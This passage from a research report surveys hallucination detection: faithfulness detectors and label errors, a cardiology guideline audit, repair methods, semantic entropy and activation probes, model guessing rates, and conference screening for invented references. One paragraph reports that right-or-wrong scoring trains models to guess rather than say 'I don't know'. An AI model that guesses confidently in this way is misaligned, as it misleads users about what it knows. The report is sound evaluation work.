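All the detectors scored lower on long documents. F1 was 0.09 lower for the plain judge and 0.23 lower for SelfCheckGPT with Claude on documents over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. These drops may partly reflect the share of unfaithful answers, which also affects F1, although Chen and colleagues read them as a sharp loss of ability. In TRIVIA+, that share falls from 40% with short documents to 28% with long ones. With constant error rates, this change alone would lower F1 by about 0.09 for the judge, which is its entire drop, and by about 0.08 for SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT therefore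 does seem to get worse with length.

### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

Finding one unsupported detail in several pages is hard for people too. After training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. RAGTruth's labels had large gaps. Blue Guardrails, which sells a hallucination detector, had two annotators independently relabel 408 RAGTruth answers, and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

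Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 answers, nearly the whole test set. A language model's labels differed from the originals on 1,546 answers, and two of the authors reviewed each of these. They found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean. The share of answers labelled faulty rose from about 35% to about 59%. Many of the missed errors are small. One source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. Others are more debatable, such as a generalization that goes slightly beyond the source, so part of the increase reflects a stricter standard.

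Errors that the annotators missed distort both error rates. If a detector flags one, the test counts a false flag, and if it overlooks one, the test counts a correct pass. Published precision is then too low, and the published detection rate is too high if the missed errors are harder to find than the labelled ones. LettuceDetect's results fit this pattern, with precision rising from 80% under the original labels to 91% under the new ones and the detection rate falling from 78% to 55%. On the 408 answers that Blue Guardrails relabelled, LettuceDetect caught only 23% of the errors. Those answers leave out its best task, writing about businesses from structured data, so the labels explain only part of the drop to 23%.

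Yu and colleagues' own detector, also called RT4CHART, caught 92% of the faulty answers under their labels, with a precision of 78%. That implies it flagged more than a third of the faithful ones. The comparison may also favour the detector, because it relies on a language model and a language model chose which labels to review. Chen and colleagues measured such an effect by scoring the judge that had three examples against labels from a language model instead of people, and its F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.93. When they flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the plain judge's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61. A published score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on who made the mistakes in the labels.

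### The audit on cardiology guidelines

To avoid relying on faulty labels, researchers can have people review what a check flags. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) took this approach with a system that answered 160 questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, so that errors would occur naturally. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims and compared each one with five passages from European treatment guidelines. The team tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times.

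The checker judged that the guidelines contradicted 606 claims. The team reviewed all of them, and a physician confirmed the ones that looked like true errors.

| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

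Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% and was highest when the system searched only the relevant section of the relevant guideline. With that setup, the checker caught 47 of 59 distinct errors in its three runs combined. Single runs caught 36% to 41%, and more than half of the errors found with each setup turned up in only one of its three runs. Repeating the whole process finds more errors but also produces more false flags. Of the distinct claims that any setup flagged in any run, 37% were true errors.

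The 59 errors include only those that at least one setup flagged. To estimate how many were missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Scaled up to all 14,274 accepted claims, this review gave an error rate of 3.2% (range 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 missed errors. The checker flagged 284 errors, so it caught roughly 39% of the estimated total, though the true detection rate could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

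By the same calculation, the checker wrongly flagged only about 2% of correct claims. More than half of its flags were still wrong, because only about 5% of the claims were false.

A stronger model, GPT-5.4, helped somewhat. It upheld 383 of the 606 flags, and 234 of those were true errors, so using it as a second stage would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but missed 50 true errors. Two language models often go wrong on the same claim, and GPT-5.4 upheld 113 of the checker's 235 mistakes. It was more useful for finding errors among the accepted claims. Of the 100 that the physician reviewed, GPT-5.4 disputed 11, and 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

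### What a system does after a flag

An operator can have HaluGate block a flagged answer, add a warning to its text, send the warning only to other software, or just record it. Răduță and colleagues recommend that a system without enough evidence search again, decline to answer, or pass the question to a person. Searching again makes sense when the documents don't mention a claim, because the right passage may exist elsewhere, but if a document contradicts the claim, the answer has to change.

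*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A checker scored each claim, and the system deleted the unsupported ones, replaced them with text from the source, or had a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system used a simpler repair, with deletion as the last resort. A language model then judged the repaired answers.

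| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% |
| Deletion | 62% | 54% |
| Replacement with source text | 72% | 62% |
| Rewriting | 79% | 65% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported text but also the most information. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date, and deletion removed both. Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." In the recall item, deleting the wrong batch number would leave readers without the detail they most need, while a successful rewrite would restore the right one. Replacement can lose the meaning even when text is counted as kept. In one restaurant review, the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence about the menu, and this counted as kept text.

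Two other judge models produced the same ranking of the repairs but widely different estimates of their effect. By one model's estimate, rewriting reduced the share of faulty answers by only 1.5 percentage points. The study didn't measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful, so it can't show which repair is best.

Repair also changes correct text. The claim checker had a precision of 40% against RAGTruth's labels, and the system edited 83.5% of the answers that RAGTruth labels as clean. Some of those edits may have fixed errors that the annotators missed, but the study's data can't show which.

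The cardiology audit gives clearer evidence of harm because people had reviewed the flagged claims. The system rewrote each answer until the checker flagged nothing, up to a limit of three rewrites. This fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors. But the checker had also wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker still flagged, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced.

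Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error. That figure leaves out errors the checker had accepted, which the system therefore never tried to fix. If the estimate of about 450 is right, there was nearly one such error for every four answers. An operator who judges a repair system by its own checker's final verdict will overlook the same kind of error on a larger scale.

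### When the source is wrong

All these checks treat the supplied documents as correct. Under the TRIVIA+ instructions, annotators must accept a clearly false statement if the article supports it. This rule makes sense for testing faithfulness, but a detector with a perfect score would still pass a false statement copied from a bad source or a lie planted on a web page for the model to repeat.

The opposite error also happens. In the cardiology audit, 87 flagged claims agreed with another source or another edition of the guidelines. A physician might accept some of them, but an outdated treatment limit can be dangerous even if it was once official.

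Adding a second model does little about a bad source. Răduță and colleagues point out that the model that writes the answer and the model that judges it may both accept a wrong but convincing passage from the search. Suppose the company widened its recall yesterday to cover a second batch, but the search returned last week's notice. An item naming only batch 4417 would be faithful to that notice, and readers with tablets from the second batch would think they were safe. To prevent this, the publisher has to check the notice's date and look for a newer version before the model writes the item.

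## Detecting likely errors without a source: semantic entropy and internal probes

Models often write from memory, with no source documents to check their answers against. Some checks therefore use only the model to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, which gives a hallucination-risk score. One way is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. Another is to examine the model's activations while it writes.

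A system can respond to a high score by declining to answer, checking the claim against an outside source, passing the question to a stronger model or sending it to a person (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*).

### Measuring disagreement between answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known score, semantic entropy. The score is meant to catch confabulations, the paper's term for statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently when asked the same question again. For example, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

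The system has the model answer a question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. An entailment model or a general language model makes that judgment, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*_K ln *p*_K)

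Suppose someone asks a model for the number of the recalled batch without supplying the notice. Six of the ten answers give 4417, three give 4471 and one gives 4714. Then

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The score would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed, and zero if all ten agreed. It would also be zero if all ten answers gave the wrong number, 4471. This can happen when the training data repeats a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues state plainly that their method does not help with such errors.

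Counting answers is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens, which some commercial services do not provide. The two versions performed about equally well.

The grouping step can cause correct answers to be flagged as likely errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The system put these answers in different groups and gave a correct answer a high entropy score.

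SelfCheckGPT, one of the detectors in the TRIVIA+ test, compares repeated answers without grouping them, so it also misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes less computation, but Wang and Zhang warn that this number may reflect a style of speaking learned in training more than the model's chance of being right.

### The original experiment

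Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. Some of the questions came with background passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy over the exact wording, without grouping, reached 0.691, and asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. Grouping by meaning helps, but at an AUROC of 0.79, a correct answer still gets a higher risk score than a wrong one in about a fifth of random pairs.

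Long answers need extra steps because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different facts. The system splits the text into claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. The model answers each question three more times, and the system averages the entropies across each claim's questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this worked better than having the model judge the claims itself. It also takes a lot of computation, since an article with 30 claims and two questions per claim would need 180 extra answers, plus the comparisons between them.

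### Results on newer models

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) includes results for GPT-4.1 on the same five question sets. The counting version of semantic entropy averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.56 on the Google searches to 0.76 on trivia. The comparison with 0.79 is rough because the two experiments may differ in their details. The score may have dropped because stronger models make fewer arbitrary mistakes, which leaves a larger share of consistent ones.

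Semantic entropy does particularly badly on common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right answers (0.060). Probes on activations had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on the same questions, so activations can contain signs of an error that don't appear in repeated answers.

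Some confident-looking mistakes are easier to catch. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the point at which nine Qwen and Llama models settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of their wrong answers, the model had given the correct one a probability of at least 20%. At 20%, ten new attempts would include the correct answer at least once about 90% of the time, revealing the disagreement.

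Combining several scores also helps. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained small classifiers to combine measures of agreement, token probabilities and the model's own judgments. They used two Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and as few as 100 labelled answers were enough for a gain. The gains were often small, such as from 0.86 to 0.88 on program code. They were larger in *BEACON* (2026), where a combined detector reached 0.81, compared with about 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for SelfCheckGPT. The gains differ partly because Chauhan and colleagues compared their classifiers with the best of many single scores, which they picked using the test answers.

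Semantic entropy can also miss errors in an article because each sentence builds on the ones before it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of consecutive false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. For example, a model that has invented a batch number may then describe the fault in that batch consistently. An editor who finds one invented detail should therefore check the sentences after it, even if their entropy scores are low.

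### Training a probe

A probe like the one in Anthropic's weapons safeguards can produce a risk score from a single answer if it is trained to predict factual errors instead of harmful content.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a way to train a probe without labelling answers as right or wrong. The developer samples multiple answers to each question in a training set, then fits a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. In use, the system can check an answer without sampling others. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss every error that semantic entropy misses.

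Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on the errors themselves. They had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and marked it as supported or not, which gave every token a label. For token *i*, the linear probe computes

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*)

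where *h*ᵢ is the list of activations from a late layer of the model, *w* and *b* are the fitted weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The risk score of a name or date is the highest score among its tokens.

In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The team judged the probe on every token early in training, but gradually shifted to judging it only on the token it scored highest in each detail. This let the probe concentrate on the digits without a penalty for giving "born in" a low score.

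Most of the work comes before deployment, when another model has to look up thousands of details. The probe then takes almost no compute to run, and it can flag a name as soon as it appears. The team also trained a version that adds small sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, to the model. This version catches more errors but can change what the model writes, so the team added a training penalty that kept the changes small.

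### How many invented details the probes catch

The table shows the share of errors each method caught with Llama 3.3 70B when its threshold allowed it to flag 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 40% | 69% | 65% |

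These rates depend on Claude's labels, which are sometimes wrong. A person who rechecked 50 of the details agreed with Claude on 84%. In a separate test, the team inserted errors, and Claude found 81% of them but wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

Suppose a draft contains 100 names and dates, of which 10 are wrong. At the rates in the top row, the probe with adapters would flag about 7 of the wrong ones and 9 of the correct ones. An editor could find most of the errors by looking up those 16 instead of all 100. If the system instead deleted everything the probe flagged, it would remove more correct details than wrong ones and leave about three errors in the text.

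Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped an answer and replaced it with "I don't know" when the probe scored any token above the threshold. To reduce errors meaningfully, the system had to withhold about half of the correct answers, and the team concluded that the probes were not reliable enough for production.

The probes look for invented details, so they may miss a false connection between real ones. For example, a draft might name a real manufacturer and a real batch but attach the batch to the wrong medicine.

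### Moving a probe to new subjects and models

Probes often do worse on subjects outside their training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on one of six subjects and tested them on the others, and they performed worse for all five open-weight models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar failure for two kinds of probe, each trained on two question sets and tested on a third. In the original semantic entropy experiment, a classifier trained on activations also lost accuracy on unfamiliar question sets. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which gives it an advantage on unfamiliar subjects.

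Obeso and colleagues' probes did generalize to medical text and mathematics. Their training prompts covered many subjects, from virus biology to court cases, so medical answers may not have differed much from the training data. The form of the text also mattered. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

The threshold may also need to change with the subject. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the science answers were hallucinated but only 2.5% of the common-sense answers. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many errors had an F1 of about 0.06 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

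Probes also require access to a model's internal activations. Customers of a commercial model usually receive only its text, so they cannot use a probe, although the model's maker can. Repeated sampling works with any model that can be run on the same question more than once.

A customer can get around this by running the finished text through an open-weight model that has its own probe. When Obeso and colleagues did this with five models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each probe scored its own model's answers. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a smaller model lacks the information needed to detect their errors. A small open model may therefore be less reliable for checking a leading commercial one. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also found that a second model's activations were enough, but tested this only on answers written from supplied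 documents.

The detectors in *CHORD* (2026) fell to near chance when moved between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models, but this doesn't necessarily contradict these results. The test applied weights fitted to one model's activations directly to another model's activations, where the same position can stand for something different. A probe has to read the activations of the model it was trained on, even when another model wrote the text.

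### How often leading models guess

The need for such a check depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is

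guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for three of the models below, and the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the company's current results. The two approximate entries are calculated from the company's published net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

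| Model and effort setting | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, of 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it guesses on more than half of the rest. Argon answers far fewer correctly but rarely guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

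These differences change how useful a check is. If a check caught 72% of each model's wrong answers and flagged 10% of the correct ones, about two thirds of its flags on Opus 5.5's answers would be right, but less than a quarter of its flags on Argon's would be. It would also have far fewer errors to find in Argon's answers. The test measures what models can recall, so the error rate would be different for a system that searches for sources before it writes.

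An operator also has to measure again when the model changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the guessing rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) attributes models' guessing to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. On such tests, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", and a guess is sometimes right, so developers who train for high scores produce models that guess. The net score on AA-Omniscience removes that incentive by subtracting a point for each wrong answer.

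### Using a risk score in a pipeline

A risk score is most useful for deciding which claims to check first. In the recall item, a high score on the batch number would make it the first thing to check, either by a search or by an editor. The order should also reflect how much harm an error would do. A wrong batch number could leave patients taking a faulty medicine, so someone should look it up even if all ten answers agree.

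A claim with a low score can still be false, because the model may have learned a mistake or the fact may have changed since its training. An operator can estimate how many errors get through by having a person check a random sample of low-scoring claims, as the physician did in the cardiology audit.

The score can also be low because the model declined to answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), which tested a related entropy score, notes that a confident "I don't know" looks the same as a confident correct answer. In those tests, the score tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones on questions about citations, so a system still has to look up every reference to check that the cited work exists.

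## Screening for nonexistent references at ICLR and ACL in 2026

In 2026, two large AI research conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language technology, rejected papers that cited works nobody could find. Each ran a program over papers' reference lists and had people confirm what it flagged. ICLR ran the check before deciding which papers to accept, and ACL ran it afterwards.

### The two procedures

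Before ICLR checked for invented references, it told authors in a post about AI-written papers and reviews that such references violated its code of ethics, because authors are responsible for whatever a model writes for them.

According to ICLR's retrospective on the review process, a program extracted the references from the conference's 19,525 valid submissions and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The organizers call its false-positive rate "significant". For example, it flagged references to real papers when authors had translated the foreign-language titles into English. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore checked the flags first. The program chairs, who run the conference, then checked every flagged reference again, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed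 nonexistent reference, meaning it rejected the paper without judging its merits, and let authors appeal.

ICLR does not report how many papers it rejected for invented references, how many appeals succeeded, or the false-positive rate. It desk-rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds, so it desk-rejected at most 4% of submissions for invented references. Even a low false-positive rate would have meant a lot of work. If each submission had 40 references, the program looked up about 780,000 of them, and wrongly flagging 1% would have produced 7,800 false flags.

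ACL ran its automated check on the final versions of accepted papers. Reviewers had already spotted many nonexistent references, and those submissions were no longer under consideration, but the check still found more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent literature. Senior organizers confirmed the flags by hand. ACL rejected the papers, although it acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. After a meeting with the association's executive, it added that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so correcting the reference list was not enough to restore the acceptance.

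An early check like ICLR's can save reviewers from spending more time on a paper that will be rejected anyway. A mistake also does the author less harm, because the paper has not yet been accepted. But the early check has to cover every submission, and it misses references that authors add when they revise. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, so a check at ACL's stage would have covered only about a quarter of the submissions. ACL's check also examined the text that readers would see, but the reviewing was already finished, and authors lost an acceptance over the same faulty reference.

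A conference could run the check at both points, for different purposes. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, recommend giving authors a checking tool before they submit, when a correction takes almost no effort. They also want conferences to track whether requested corrections reach the final version, which a second run of the program could show.

### How common invented references are

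The best-known audit covers NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) traces 100 of them to 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers before it was accepted.

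A second audit found a much higher rate. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their program RefChecker on accepted papers from four conferences. Roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. GPTZero's figure includes papers with only one, so the gap would be wider if both audits used the same threshold.

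Much of the difference comes from what each audit counts. GPTZero published confirmed cases, so its total is a minimum. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran their own checker on 50 of the same papers and found 36 invented references that GPTZero had not listed. Russinovich and colleagues count likely cases, including real works with a substantially wrong author list.

Even a low error rate in RefChecker could also inflate the higher figure. The 50 NeurIPS papers had about 53 references each. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.7% of real references at random, about one paper in twenty would get two or more false flags. RefChecker runs a web search on references it cannot find, which should remove many such errors. The true share for NeurIPS is probably above 1.1%, but it is uncertain by how much.

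Figures for other venues fall between these two. Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, including the SIGCSE TS conference. Stringhini and Blackburn screened submissions to two conferences they helped run and report a count from USENIX Security.

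| Papers | Share with invented references |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted (GPTZero) | 1.1% |
| USENIX Security 2026, first round of submissions | 1.8% |
| ACSAC 2025, submissions | 2.0% |
| SIGCSE TS 2026, published | 2.3% |
| ICWSM 2026, January submissions | 3.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, published | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025, accepted (RefChecker) | about 5%, with two or more |

The share of references that are invented is much smaller than the share of papers that contain one, because such a paper usually has dozens of real references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The method takes the rate of references whose titles match nothing in the databases and subtracts the rate from before language models came into wide use, which removes most of the error from real works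 that the databases never listed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the resulting rates, which range from 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on the social-science server SSRN. On arXiv, where most AI papers appear, the rate was 0.39%.

Badalova and Mayr also summarize an audit in *The Lancet* that found far fewer. It confirmed 4,046 invented references among about 97 million in biomedical papers, or one in 24,000. Yin's estimate for the same collection in 2025 is 0.27%, or one in 370. The *Lancet* audit covered a longer period. It also verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it could not catch invented references without one. Its trend is still informative because it used one method throughout. It found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early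 2026.

The rise may not last. A Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent works. Conference papers reflect this improvement late, because authors may have written them months earlier with older models.

### From a reference to a verdict

A checker first has to extract the references from the paper, usually a PDF, and split each one into title, authors, venue, year and any identifiers. Stringhini and Blackburn found that existing software could not do this reliably. Their own checker, Hallucinator, uses rules they wrote for 20 reference formats.

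If the reference has a DOI or an arXiv number, the program looks up the work registered under it. A number that leads nowhere, or to a different paper, is a warning sign. Many real references have no identifier, though, so the program also searches databases for the title. Sakai and colleagues compare two titles with

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer title)

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one title into the other. Suppose a reference gives the famous paper "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attention Is All We Need". The change takes three edits and the longer title has 25 characters, so the similarity is 0.88. Sakai and colleagues require 0.9, so they would send this reference to a person. In a title of 80 characters, replacing a whole seven-letter word would still give 0.91, and the reference would pass.

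The program then compares the authors and perhaps the venue. Venues are difficult because one conference can have several names and a paper often appears as a preprint before a conference publishes it. Hallucinator therefore ignores venue and year. CiteAudit, the checker that Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, developed, includes them but allows for ordinary differences between a preprint and its published version. Its rule is

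verdict = *c*(title) × *c*(authors) × *c*(identifier) × *c*(venue) × *c*(year)

where each *c* is 1 if that field agrees with the record and 0 if it does not. One zero makes the whole reference "fake".

CiteAudit first looks for a reference among those it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, and it consults scholarly sources such as Google Scholar only if the web evidence is not enough. A language model compares the fields in the web and scholarly searches.

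The final decision should distinguish "not found" from "could not check". Databases limit how many queries a program may send, so some queries may go unanswered, and an unanswered query doesn't show whether the reference exists.

Running the checkers takes little time or money compared with having people review the references they flag. Hallucinator processed 9,777 references in 22 minutes. At that rate, 780,000 would take a little over a day. RefChecker cost about four cents per paper in one scan, or roughly $780 for as many papers as ICLR received.

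### Why checkers flag real references

İlter's correction of an earlier result is the clearest warning about extraction errors. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of references in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) rechecked the same surveys, using references from their source files instead of the PDFs, and found that only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were invented.

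The first program had read past the end of many DOIs into the text that followed, so real identifiers looked broken. It had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 invented references. İlter matched 731 of the 939 supposedly nonexistent references to entries in the source files, and none was invented.

Other errors arise after extraction. In the 50 NeurIPS papers, Hallucinator flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and Stringhini and Blackburn confirmed that 107 of those were invented. Of the 65 false flags, 32 came from extraction, 10 from works missing from the databases, and 23 from differences in how the paper and the database listed authors. For example, a reference may name a company as author where the database lists its staff. The precision of 62% is unusually high because the papers were chosen for containing invented references.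 About 4% of their references were invented, several times the usual rate.

Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references had problems, ranging from nonexistent works to a wrong venue.

| Checker | Problem references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
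| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

The ranking is unreliable because the sample is small and nearly two thirds of the references come from one document. But Hallucinator flagged 39% of correct references in this sample, compared with under 3% in its developers' own test on NeurIPS papers.

The number of flags in a paper is useful for deciding which papers to review first. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, of which 295 had an invented reference. Only 5% of papers with one flag had an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flags. Reviewing only papers with four or more flags would have reduced the work from 2,950 papers to 77 but found only 59 of the 295.

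Invented references can also pass a lookup. Nine of İlter's 13 combined parts of real publications with false details. One gave the correct arXiv number for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and an altered title. A check that only tested whether the number worked would have accepted it. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, so finding the other seven required reading the entries closely.

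The databases themselves list papers that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found one in Google Scholar that other papers had cited. Stringhini and Blackburn also found such entries and traced them to AI-generated papers that Google Scholar had indexed. A checker that accepts any search result as proof that a paper exists will pass these references, and each paper that repeats them makes the false entries look more credible.

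### The HALLMARK benchmark

HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, compares checkers on the same references. Of its 2,526 entries, 1,036 are correct records of machine-learning papers, and the rest have errors of 14 types. The easiest type to verify is a DOI that leads nowhere. Harder types include a real paper's authors attached to an invented title, a title one or two words away from a real one, and an entirely invented but realistic work. The team made most of the errors by altering real records or having models write false ones, and collected 108 from published papers.

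The table shows results on 1,119 of the entries. The last two columns give the precision calculated with the formula at base rates of 2%, which Kim and colleagues treat as realistic, and 0.4%, which is close to Yin's estimate for references on arXiv.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9% | 2% |
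| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookup | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookup | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | 0.967 | 0.478 | 4% | 1% |
| Cascade of bibtex-updater and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% | 10% |

The cascade begins with bibtex-updater, a program that uses fixed rules to compare each entry with databases. It accepts the entry, flags it or marks it uncertain. Only uncertain entries go to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can make up to five lookups. If neither stage can settle an entry, the cascade flags it.

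Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. Its stages partly mirror the benchmark's error types, so they present the cascade's result as an upper bound. On a second set of entries, the cascade's false-positive rate was 0.058.

### Three ways the checkers fail

Giving a model access to databases can increase false flags, because the model may treat a missing record in one database as proof that the paper was invented. With optional access to bibtex-updater, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 13% to 43%. The effect is less clear for GPT-5.1, which already flagged 41% of correct entries without any lookup. Suppose three databases each lack 15% of real papers, independently. A rule that flags a paper missing from any of them would flag 39% of real papers, while a rule that requires all three to lack it would flag 0.3%. Real gaps overlap, so the second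 rate would be higher in practice, but requiring agreement would still reduce false flags. Kim and colleagues recommend sending a paper that is missing from one database to a person instead of flagging it.

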